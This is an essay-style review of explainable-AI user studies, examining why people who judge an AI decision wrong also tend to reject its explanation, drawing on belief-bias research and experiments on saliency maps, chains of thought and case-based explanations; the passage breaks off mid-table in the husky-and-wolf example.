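# Why users who detect a wrong decision also tend to reject its explanation

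## What is observed when users doubt a decision and reject its explanation

Many AI systems show a reason along with their output. A program that sorts photographs may highlight the part of the picture that most influenced the result, and a chatbot may write out the steps that lead to its answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops such explanations and tests them on people. In several XAI user studies, people who thought the system got a case wrong also tended to rate its explanation poorly.

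Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, labels a photograph of a herring gull "albatross". It also displays a saliency map, an overlay marking the regions that supposedly influenced the label. The map highlights the open sea behind the bird and almost none of the bird itself. A user who knows gulls sees that the label is wrong, and when a researcher asks her about the map, she says it is bad too. Another user, who cannot tell a gull from an albatross, accepts the label and may find the map sensible because albatrosses live at sea.

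The label is the decision, the part of the output that can be right or wrong. In other systems the decision is a diagnosis, an answer to a question or a verdict on a claim. The map is the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, sort explanation methods for classifiers into three families. Feature-importance methods, which include saliency maps, estimate how much each part of the input counted. Case-based methods show similar examples, such as three training photographs that the classifier treats as close to the new one. Counterfactual methods alter the input until the decision changes, producing a nearby case that would have received a different label. Language models also give explanations in prose, chiefly the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that a model gives before or with its answer.

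### Bad reasons, or a false account of the model

When the gull-watcher calls the map bad, her complaint could be about the classifier's reasons or about the map's accuracy. If the classifier did rely on the sea, the map accurately shows a foolish way to identify a bird. But the classifier may have relied on the shape of the bill, and the method that draws the maps may have put the colour in the wrong place. In that case the map is wrong about the model. She cannot tell from the screen which of these happened, and neither can a researcher who reads her rating afterwards.

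In XAI research, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes the contrast as one between consistency with the internal decision model and agreement with human intuition. A third property, explanation correctness, is whether what the explanation states about the case is factually true. If the gull's label came with the sentence "the bird has a dark back and a long hooked bill", anyone could check that sentence against the photograph without knowing how the classifier works.

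Faithfulness and plausibility diverge most clearly when the decision is wrong. A faithful explanation of a mistake should look implausible to someone who sees the mistake, because it shows the poor reasons behind it. A low plausibility rating on a wrong decision may therefore be a sign that the explanation is faithful. This is only a tendency, since some mistakes have reasonable grounds. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) describes an image that the dataset labels "pot pie" and the classifier labelled "lemon". The explanation highlighted the pulp of a lemon as the important feature, and participants who saw it rated the wrong label as more correct. Across understandable misclassifications like this one, the average correctness rating was 3.04 with the highlighted feature and 2.83 without it, a small difference that was significant on a one-tailed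 test.

An explanation can also be plausible without any basis for calling it faithful. In one condition of their experiment, Pafla and colleagues showed answers from BERT, a language model that finds answers in a text, with explanations written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had no access to BERT's workings and was told to explain "why the provided answer is correct", even when the answer was wrong.

The wording of the question partly determines whether participants rate how good the model's reasons are or how accurately the explanation reports them. Hase and Bansal showed 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics a model's classifications of film reviews and census records, with the true label next to each prediction. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They were told to give high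 marks to an explanation that shows the model's reasons, whether or not the prediction is right. The average ratings were 4.44 for right predictions and 4.12 for wrong ones on the reviews, and 5.09 and 4.64 on the census records. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both ratings were lower for wrong predictions and the study was small, so a modest effect is possible. Although the students could see which predictions were wrong, they rated the explanations for them only slightly lower, if at all. This suggests that people can distinguish bad reasons from a false account of the reasons when told to. Most studies give no such instruction and ask whether an explanation is helpful, useful or of good quality.

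### Wrong decisions and doubted decisions

A wrong decision gives users a reason to reject its explanation only if they doubt the decision, meaning they believe it is wrong. Studies can therefore make two different comparisons. They can compare explanations of wrong and right decisions, using an answer key that participants do not see, or explanations of decisions that participants doubt and accept, regardless of the answer key. Users can doubt a right decision, which is a false alarm, or accept a wrong one, which is a missed error. Error detection means doubting a decision that is actually wrong.

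Simple arithmetic connects the comparisons. Let *d* be the share of wrong decisions that users detect. The average rating of explanations for wrong decisions is then

*d* × (rating when detected) + (1 − *d*) × (rating when missed).

Suppose users rate the explanation of an error they miss the same as the explanation of a right decision. The average gap in ratings between right and wrong decisions then equals *d*, the share of errors users detect, times the drop in rating when they detect one. If detecting an error lowers the rating by two points and users detect one error in ten, the gap is 0.2 points, which a study of ordinary size could easily miss. If they detect nine in ten, the gap is 1.8 points. Two studies could therefore find very different gaps even if their users react to detected errors in the same way.

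The assumption about missed errors may be false, and the calculation is complicated by users who mistake right decisions for wrong ones. Even so, the formula is a reason to check, for every result in this area, how many of the errors participants had noticed.

### Flaws that participants flagged and flaws that they missed

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) reports the largest experiment considered here, which recorded what participants noticed. Each of 800 crowdworkers judged a single moral verdict by an AI system. The verdicts concerned everyday social situations from the MORALISE collection, each with a picture, a short text and a label, acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers took 200 situations with each label and prepared two versions of each situation, one in which the verdict matched the label and one in which it did not.

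Each verdict came with a chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote clean chains, with instructions to use only what the picture and text show and to include every necessary step. A second model and two human annotators then checked them for errors. The researchers created flawed versions with a small local edit that removed a step the verdict depends on (omission), made a sentence contradict an earlier one (contradiction), or inserted a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supports (hallucination). They independently varied whether the chain sounded hedged, neutral or confident.

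Every participant saw one situation, one chain and one verdict, and answered three questions in the same order:

- "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" (yes or no)
- "How much do you agree with the model's final judgment?" (1 to 7)
- "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?" (1 to 7)

The averages below combine matching and non-matching verdicts, as Park and colleagues do in their main analysis.

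| Reasoning chain | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but well under half of the omissions. An omission leaves no text to point at, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Across all chains, 50.4% of participants reported an error when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust were almost the same.

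For the flawed chains, Park and colleagues also divided the answers by whether the participant had flagged the flaw. Average trust in the system was 1.99 among participants who had flagged it and 3.12 among those who had missed it, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.23 for clean chains. Agreement followed the same pattern, with 3.30 for participants who had flagged the flaw, 4.08 for those who had missed it and 4.21 for clean chains. In 27.5% of omission trials, participants missed the flaw and reported high agreement or high trust, about double the share for contradictions and hallucinations.

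Among the three answers, agreement correlated with trust at 0.82 over the whole experiment, error reports with trust at −0.45, and error reports with agreement at −0.29. Squaring these coefficients shows that agreement and trust share about two thirds of their variance, error reports and trust about a fifth, and error reports and agreement less than a tenth.

The yes-or-no question was about errors in the reasoning, so a participant who answered "yes" had faulted the explanation but had not necessarily doubted the decision. The agreement rating reflects doubt about the decision. The trust question was about the system and its future judgments, and participants did not rate the chain as an explanation. The coefficient between error reports and agreement is therefore the closest match to the opening example of the gull. At −0.29, it is the weakest of the three. People who disagreed with a verdict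 were more likely to find fault with the reasoning, but many did one without the other.

The link is clearer in the clean chains, where the checks had found no errors. Only 4% of participants reported an error in a clean chain when the verdict matched the MORALISE label, compared with 27% when it did not. The labels record what annotators thought acceptable, so a "wrong" verdict here is simply one that differs from their judgment. Average agreement was 5.86 in the matching cases and 2.54 in the others, so participants clearly doubted many of the non-matching verdicts. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants may take their disagreement with a verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning.

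The verdict itself probably explains part of the difference in trust between 1.99 and 3.12. In the same breakdown, participants flagged flaws more often when the verdict was also wrong. For contradictions, the rates were 82% with a non-matching verdict and 55% with a matching one. Participants who flagged flaws were therefore more likely to have seen a non-matching verdict, and trust was far lower with those verdicts whether or not the reasoning was flawed. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming equal numbers in every condition, shows that this imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.4 points, roughly a third of the 1.13-point difference.

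A different question order might also have weakened or strengthened the correlations. Every participant had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before giving the two ratings, and someone who has just ticked "yes" may feel bound to be consistent and give lower ratings. The researchers assigned the flaws at random but could not control who noticed them, and they say their results do not show that agreement causes inattention.

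### Trust that hardly moves

*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis from LUT University in Finland, seems to contradict all this. Eight participants rated explanations for the automatic detection of hate speech. Each saw 100 texts under four conditions: the output of a BERT classifier alone, an independent explanation by a GPT model, a GPT explanation written with access to BERT's label, and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores, which show how much each word contributed to the classifier's output. Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, giving 9,600 ratings in total.

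The GPT explanations scored higher than the bare output on all three scales. When the classification was wrong, trust was still 96 to 98% as high as when it was right. In Park and colleagues' experiment, trust for clean chains was 44% as high with non-matching verdicts (an average of 1.97) as with matching ones (4.45).

The participants' ratings of faithfulness were no better informed, as their correlation with the measure of true faithfulness was below 0.03. However, Aziz took that measure from HateXplain, one of the three datasets, in which human annotators marked the words that they thought justified the label. An explanation that picks out the same words agrees with the annotators but may not describe what influenced the classifier.

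The 9,600 ratings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only a third concern trust, and all of them come from eight people, who gave 1,200 each. Someone rating four hundred outputs may fall into a habit of giving fours. A percentage can also make a difference look small on a scale that starts at 1, since even the worst rating is 20% of the best. If the average for right classifications was 4, then 96% of it is 3.84. These are reasons to be careful with the exact figure, but the difference in trust between right and wrong classifications is still small.

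Both findings can still be true, because Aziz compares wrong classifications with right ones, while the figures of 1.99 and 3.12 compare noticed flaws with unnoticed ones. By the formula above, trust should differ little between right and wrong classifications if people mark down the errors they notice but notice very few. If noticing a wrong classification cut trust by 38%, as flagging a flaw did in the moral-verdict experiment (from 3.23 to 1.99), an average fall of 2 to 4% would mean that the raters noticed between one in twenty and one in ten of the errors.

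It is unclear whether the participants noticed so few errors, because the thesis's summary of results gives no rate of error detection. Most people have opinions about hate speech, so it would be a little surprising if eight adults had overlooked nine in ten mislabelled texts. They may have disagreed with the official labels and so not seen the "errors" as errors. They may have dropped their doubts after reading the fluent GPT explanations. Or they may have seen the errors and rated the prose anyway. The reconciliation works only if one of the first two happened.

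### Ratings of the decision and the explanation on the same item

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people judge the decision and the explanation on the same screen. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits with the label a neural network had assigned and, as the explanation, three similar examples from the training data. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how correct the label was and how helpful the explanation was. Half of the digits were Arabic numerals, and the other half came from Kannada, a script of southern India that participants were not expected to know. Errors were therefore easier to spot in the Arabic numerals, while the type of network and the form of the explanation stayed the same.

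With the familiar digits, participants identified 77% of the misclassifications as errors, and average helpfulness fell by 1.28 points, from 4.77 for right labels to 3.49 for wrong ones. With the Kannada digits, they identified 43%, and helpfulness fell by 0.66 points, from 4.37 to 3.71. Participants recognised a little over half as many errors with the Kannada digits, and the drop in helpfulness was about half as large. That is close to what the formula predicts for users who rate the explanation lower only when they have caught the mistake.

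Two scripts provide only two data points. The identification rates also leave out ratings at the middle of the scale, so the true shares of detected errors are lower. Ford and Keane do not report helpfulness separately for detected and missed errors, which would settle the question directly. They favour a different interpretation, that people call an explanation helpful when the task felt easy. Consistent with this, explanations for correct Kannada labels were also rated less helpful than those for correct labels on familiar digits. Helpfulness ratings differed between the scripts, but participants' trust in the system, measured by a questionnaire after each script, did not differ significantly.

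Pafla and colleagues found a similar gap with text. Their 136 participants read short passages with a question and an answer, decided whether the answer was right, and rated the quality and helpfulness of the explanation. Half of the answers were wrong, and nobody told the participants which. They accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and recognised 283 of the 544 wrong ones. They rated explanations of right answers higher on quality and helpfulness, and the correctness of the answer affected most of these ratings far more than the type of explanation did. For the quality of the saliency maps, for example, the test statistic was 100.7 for answer correctness and 5.1 (not significant) for explanation type. The types compared were maps made by people, maps made by two different algorithms, and a plain highlight of the answer.

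Participants who found the explanations less helpful judged the answers more accurately (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI less (−0.38). In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, someone who distrusts every answer will catch all the errors but still score only 50%, so these correlations don't establish that scepticism makes people better at spotting wrong answers. The data also don't rule out that the wrong answers simply had worse explanations. In the condition where people provided the explanations, those for wrong answers were sincere misunderstandings of the passage, and a careful reader would have had good reason to rate them lower without considering the answer.

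If users reject explanations because they have detected a wrong decision, then users who see nothing wrong with a decision should object little to even a visibly bad explanation. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) offers some support. Its participants guessed people's ages from photographs with the help of a model's estimate. Faulty saliency maps did not significantly reduce how closely participants followed the model, even when its estimate was inaccurate. Most participants called the explanations reasonable, including maps that were plainly not focused on the face. On a seven-point scale, maps of random regions averaged 4.71 and good ones 5.37. It is hard to judge age from a photograph with certainty, so participants seldom had firm grounds to think the estimate wrong.

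The drop in ratings can occur even when the explanation gives no reasons. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants checked factual claims with the help of an AI verdict and could open the underlying documents. They rated the explanation's usefulness at 5.30 out of 7 when the verdict was right and 4.56 when it was wrong. One group received only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the system's certainty. Their ratings fell from 5.16 for right verdicts to 4.24 for wrong ones, a larger drop than in either of the groups that received real explanations. The sentence contained no reasoning that could have been worse when the verdict was wrong, but participants could discover from the documents that a verdict was wrong.

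Researchers account for this pattern in three ways. The first is that users judge the explanation by the decision, much as people with a belief bias judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. The second is that the explanation helps users notice the error. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), saliency maps helped participants predict a classifier's labels for images it misclassified. The third is that explanations make errors harder to notice for users who have not already seen them. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), participants rated misclassified digits as slightly more correct when similar examples accompanied the label (1.82) than when they did not (1.62).

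## The view that users judge the explanation by the decision

A user usually finds a decision easier to judge than its explanation. She may know the right label for a photograph before she reads anything else, but she cannot check a saliency map against the inside of the classifier, and a chain of thought may run to a dozen sentences. If she is sure the decision is wrong but unsure about the explanation, she can take a shortcut and assume the explanation is bad too. Her low rating would then reflect the decision, and a researcher would learn little from it about the explanation. This would account for the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, where ratings fell for wrong verdicts even when the explanation contained no reasons.

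Psychologists have claimed evidence of a similar shortcut since the 1920s, in experiments where people judge arguments.

### Belief bias in judging arguments

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the premises guarantee the conclusion. In an example with invented words, all zint are thade, and some thade are snaff. It does not follow that some zint are snaff, because the thade that are snaff may all be something other than zint. If we replace zint with diamonds, thade with gems and snaff with transparent things, the argument is still invalid, but it looks better because some diamonds really are transparent. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used pairs like this to test language models, adapting a method that psychologists had developed for people.

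Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave 24 undergraduates four short passages written like current affairs articles, one for each kind of argument, and asked whether a given conclusion followed from each. They told participants to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The examples below come from the passage on smoking, and the acceptance rates cover all four topics.

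| Kind of argument | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
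| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The invalid argument with the believable conclusion misled people most. It fails because both premises would be true and the conclusion false in a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes and cheap cigarettes are harmless. Yet 92% of participants accepted it, as many as accepted the valid argument for the same conclusion. Participants were right 92% of the time when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

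Each percentage is based on only 24 answers, but the effect has also appeared in a larger study. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) tested 157 people, who were less accurate and took longer to respond when a conclusion's validity and its believability conflicted.

Some psychologists doubted that belief interferes with logic at all. People may reason correctly from premises they have misread, for instance by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) accounted for 80% of participants' decisions in one experiment by applying rational rules to each person's reading of the premises. Evans and his co-authors therefore chose premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some C are B", which mean the same when reversed. Reversing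 the premises could not have caused the errors, yet belief still had a large effect.

Participants also explained their answers aloud. Evans and colleagues took some explanations to be rationalisations of a decision already made. Others showed genuine reasoning from the premises to the conclusion, and there belief still had a small influence. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* describes this pattern in terms of order, with belief mattering most among people who referred to the conclusion first and logic being better among those who started with the premises. An interface that shows the decision above the explanation may therefore encourage users to read in the order that gives belief the most influence.

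### Weaker reasoning or a lower bar for acceptance

The table contains a second pattern, which psychologists were still arguing about in the 2010s. Participants accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but did not distinguish between them at all when it was believable. Perhaps people examine an argument properly only if its conclusion bothers them, which would mean that belief changes the reasoning itself.

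The alternative is that people reason equally well either way but demand less of an argument when they already believe its conclusion. Suppose that every argument gives people an impression of strength, and that these impressions follow a bell curve that sits one standard deviation higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones. People accept an argument when the impression exceeds a threshold. With a high threshold for unbelievable conclusions, they might accept 54% of the valid arguments and 18% of the invalid ones, a gap of 36 points. If the threshold is 1.8 standard deviations lower for believable conclusions, they would accept 97% and 82%, a gap of only 15 points, even though they can tell valid and invalid arguments apart just as well. The 1983 results showed no gap at all, but 24 participants are too few to read much into the difference from this example.

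The answer affects how an evaluator should treat ratings of explanations. If doubt only makes users apply a stricter standard, a user who doubts a decision still notices which of two explanations is better but rates both lower. If belief changes the reasoning, a user who accepts a decision hardly examines its explanation and could rate a bad one as highly as a good one. In that case, ratings from people who doubt the decision would be more informative, which would be a reason not to discard them as biased.

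Neither judgement may come first. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting each part of a problem to argue that belief and logic operate in parallel, and that people need extra time when the two disagree. The view requires only that a user's opinion of the decision changes her rating of the explanation, which could happen even if she forms both judgements at once.

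### When users already know the answer

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) brought the idea into XAI in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They were concerned about a common test in which participants see an explanation and try to predict the model's answer. If the model is usually right, participants can predict its answer by answering the question themselves, and researchers may wrongly credit the explanation for those accurate predictions.

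They tested this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. One was an ordinary model that performed well. They trained another to follow a silly rule, which was to find the last word of the question and answer with its first occurrence in the passage. Asked "When was the word first recorded?", this model might answer "recorded". Participants saw the question and passage, marked the words they expected the model to choose, and then saw its actual answer. Some also saw highlights on the ten words that mattered most to the answer, according to one of two methods. The gradient method estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The integrated gradients method adds up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one.

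| Share of predictions that matched the model | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without highlights, participants facing the silly rule gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer, even though they had seen the model's real answer after every question. They did much better with highlights, but which of the two methods helped more depended on the model. Integrated gradients worked better when participants could use their own knowledge, and plain gradients worked better when they could not.

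In another experiment, 48 people looked at highlights from two models and chose the model likely to perform better. They usually picked the good model over the one with the silly rule, with 89% accuracy when the highlights came from gradients and 95% when they came from integrated gradients. When the alternative was a mediocre model whose answers were closer to what people expect, accuracy was 85% with gradients but 52% with integrated gradients, which is about chance. In half of their comments on integrated gradients in this comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these highlights may still be the more faithful ones.

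An evaluation that uses only a good model could therefore recommend the wrong method. These experiments show that people rely on what they already believe when the task allows it. They do not show that people rate explanations lower for wrong decisions, because no participant rated an explanation. The paper also cites evidence that time pressure strengthens belief bias, and crowdworkers earn more per hour if they work fast. Since many XAI studies recruit crowdworkers, they may overstate how much careful users rely on their opinion of the decision.

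### Wrong outputs in familiar and unfamiliar domains

If users judge the explanation by the decision, their ratings should depend on whether they know enough to judge the decision. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. Participants in the familiar condition tested an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, sex, units drunk, duration of drinking and whether the stomach was full. The others tested an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The chemical cases used the same numbers and logic, with pH replacing units of alcohol, for example, so that only the subject differed.

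Each participant saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a one-sentence explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the explanation was. Some explanations were causal ("because she drank few units of alcohol") and others counterfactual ("if she had drunk more units of alcohol"). The alcohol app's decisions were correct in the first two experiments, which had 177 and 173 participants. Participants found explanations more helpful in the familiar domain than in the unfamiliar one.

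In Experiments 3a and 3b, with 184 and 186 participants, the researchers reversed both the decisions and the explanations. Someone under the limit was now reported as over it, and according to the explanations, drinking fewer units put a person over the limit. This time participants found the explanations less helpful in the familiar domain, and the difference was large. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, was .34 in Experiment 3a and .40 in Experiment 3b. In the first two experiments it had been .08 and .035, in the opposite direction. Familiarity therefore raises ratings of explanations that fit what people know and lowers ratings of those that do not. For the chemical app, right and wrong had no real meaning, because the app was fictional and participants had nothing to compare it with.

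However, the decision and the explanation were wrong in the same cases, so a participant could have rejected the explanation either because she saw that the decision was wrong or because the explanation itself was absurd. For example, a participant could object to the claim that someone is over the limit because they drank very little, even without knowing that person's blood alcohol level.

The design of the study makes the second possibility quite likely. Celar and Byrne had selected only cases close to the legal limit, where it is hard to tell which decision is right. In Experiment 3a, after rating the explanations, participants predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases of the same kind. In the familiar domain, their predictions matched the inverted decisions 42% of the time, and so matched the correct decisions 58% of the time. That is not far above guessing, although the misleading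 examples they had seen beforehand may have lowered it. People who can barely tell which decision is right in such cases have little reason to reject an explanation because of the decision, and a much better reason to reject it because the explanation itself is backwards.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people's knowledge of a subject affects their judgments, but weak evidence about which part of the output they judged first. Celar and Byrne call for studies that pair incorrect decisions with correct explanations.

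### Surprise at the decision and loss of trust

A study of job applications comes closer to the situation in which a user notices a wrong decision. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score and gave their own score from 0 to 100. For three applicants, the algorithm's score agreed with a benchmark from graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was biased downwards by 40%. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five qualifications had raised or lowered the algorithm's score.

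After each applicant, participants rated how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had returned a value they expected, which measured surprise. On scales from 1 to 5, average surprise was 3.36 for inaccurate scores and 2.74 for accurate ones, while average trust was 2.53 for inaccurate scores and 2.97 for accurate ones, a difference of 0.44 points. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. With surprise included, the direct effect of accuracy on trust was −0.01, so violated expectations statistically accounted for the whole effect.

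Surprise explained participants' behaviour less well. Their own scores were about 12 points further from the algorithm's when the algorithm was inaccurate, and surprise accounted for only about 5 of those points. The researchers suggest that some participants stayed close to the algorithm's number simply because they had just seen it.

This fits the idea that a user compares the decision with her own judgement and withdraws trust when the two differ. The bar charts did not make participants more surprised by the wrong scores, although the researchers had designed the charts to clash visibly with the CVs. The surprise seems to have come mostly from comparing the score with the CV. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw bar charts even stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not.

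The mediation result calls for some caution because the researchers assigned accurate and inaccurate scores but could not assign surprise. Participants also answered the questions about surprise and trust together, so someone annoyed by a score could have responded negatively to both. The researchers had preregistered the system's perceived competence as the mediator and switched to violated expectations while writing the paper. More importantly here, participants did not rate the explanations. The study shows how a doubted decision might lower trust in a system, but applying this to explanations requires assuming that their ratings would fall too.

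Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked people whether they were relying on a model's labels or its explanations. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed recognition software. They saw photographs with the model's labels and saliency maps, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason. Some saw a normal model and others a defective one. The defects included training on wrong labels, accidentally resetting the model's top layer, and testing the model on breeds it had never learned.

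Participants rejected the models with these defects, mostly because the models' labels were wrong, according to the reasons they gave. They rarely mentioned the maps when the top layer had been reset. For the model with wrong training labels, the median recommendation was 1 or 2 depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for the normal model. So people relied on decisions more than explanations to spot a defective model.

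Doubts about the explanation influenced participants less than wrong labels did. One model had learned to rely on the background of the pictures, a spurious correlation that can give the right label for the wrong reason. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they rejected it less clearly than the models with other defects. Median recommendations were 2 for two types of map and 3 for the third, answers varied more, and some participants would still have sold the model.

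But these participants noticed that the maps looked wrong, and they apparently had less reason to complain about the labels. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view, in which people have no opinion of an explanation apart from their opinion of the decision. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the decision counts for more when both are available. Even the weaker version may depend on the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that dog breeds may have made the labels easy to use, and that people with no knowledge of a subject might behave differently.

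### Whether the inference is a bias

Someone who infers from a wrong decision that its explanation is bad may be reasoning well, although the term "belief bias" implies a mistake. An argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise or an invalid inference, because valid reasoning from true premises guarantees a true conclusion. Suppose the classifier from the opening example came with this argument: every large seabird with a dark back is an albatross, this is a large seabird with a dark back, and so this is an albatross. A user who knows that the bird is a gull can rightly reject the argument without examining it, even if she cannot say where it goes wrong.

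The participants in the 1983 experiment could not defend their answers this way, because they had been told to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Users of AI systems get no such instruction. Researchers typically ask them whether an explanation is good or helpful, so a response that is an error in the syllogism task can be correct in an XAI study. Some of the people in the moral-verdict experiment who reported errors in clean reasoning may have been reasonably rejecting an unstated moral premise.

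The inference works even when the user cannot identify a suspicious premise. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. Suppose a user is 90% sure that the conclusion of a valid argument with three premises is false. The premises' probabilities of being false must then add up to at least 90%, which could mean 30% each. In that case, she can think each premise is probably true and still be right to reject the argument as a whole.

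In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues tested whether people's degrees of confidence respect principles of this sort. For most of the arguments in the experiment, people respected them more often than chance, whether or not the premises were believable. When people deviated, they were mostly too unsure of arguments with unbelievable premises. The researchers conclude that belief bias does not require two distinct reasoning processes. However, their experiment varied how believable the premises were, whereas a user who doubts a decision starts from the conclusion.

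A wrong decision does not prove that a premise in its explanation is false if the explanation only makes the decision likely. A system might classify a shadow on a scan as a tumour because its edge is irregular and most shadows with irregular edges are tumours. If the shadow turns out to be harmless, both statements can still be true, and they were still good reasons for the decision. The wrong decision is at most a sign that the explanation may be faulty.

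A wrong decision is a stronger sign of a faulty explanation when faulty evidence leads to errors much more often than sound evidence does. Suppose a system decides 80 cases with sound evidence and 20 with faulty evidence, and is wrong in 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. It then makes 8 wrong decisions from sound evidence and 10 from faulty evidence. A user who learns that a decision is wrong should raise her estimate of the probability that the explanation is faulty from 20% to 56% (10 out of 18). But if she rejects the explanation of every wrong decision, she will reject 8 sound explanations along with the 10 faulty ones. If faulty evidence led to errors just as often as sound evidence, she would learn nothing about the explanation from a wrong decision.

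The argument does not apply to an explanation that only describes the model. The gull-watcher's saliency map has no premises about the bird, so it can be accurate whether the label is right or wrong. She would be mistaken to conclude from the wrong label alone that the map misrepresents the classifier, unless she knows that the method produces less accurate maps when the classifier errs.

A chain of thought can be both an argument for the answer and an account of how the model reached it. A wrong answer may reveal a flaw in the argument, but the chain could still be an accurate account of the model's flawed reasoning. A user who rates the chain "wrong" could therefore be right about the argument but mistaken about the account.

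Testers also have a practical reason to give the decision more weight than a map. Someone who knows dogs can check a breed label by looking at the dog, but she can't easily check whether a map is accurate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later built models that verifiably relied on irrelevant features of the training images (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes indicated such reliance in models that had none. When explanations are of this quality, the labels give a tester more reliable evidence than the maps do.

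## The view that the explanation reveals the error

Users sometimes cannot tell whether a decision is right but can tell whether the evidence given for it is correct. Few people can tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow, but anyone can see in a photograph whether the bird has a striped chest. Suppose a classifier answers "Le Conte's" and its explanation lists "no stripes on the chest". If the bird's chest is plainly striped, the explanation gives the user her first reason to doubt the answer.

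The explanation shows the user what evidence the system used. If that evidence does not match what she thinks should matter, or what she can see for herself, she becomes less confident in the decision. She ends up with a low opinion of both the decision and the explanation, just as she would if she had judged the explanation by the decision. But here the explanation caused the doubt, so a researcher who dismissed her low rating of the explanation as bias would overlook her reason for it.

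Much of the evidence comes from experiments between 2016 and 2022 with image classifiers that were far weaker than current systems. The experiments are still useful for learning how people react to odd evidence, but they are a poor guide to how often explanations of today's models look odd.

### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave an early demonstration and introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single decision by any classifier. LIME alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, it then displays the regions that most supported the label.

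The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. On 60 new photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten photographs with the classifier's labels to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight labels were right. In the other two photographs, the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf.

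The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
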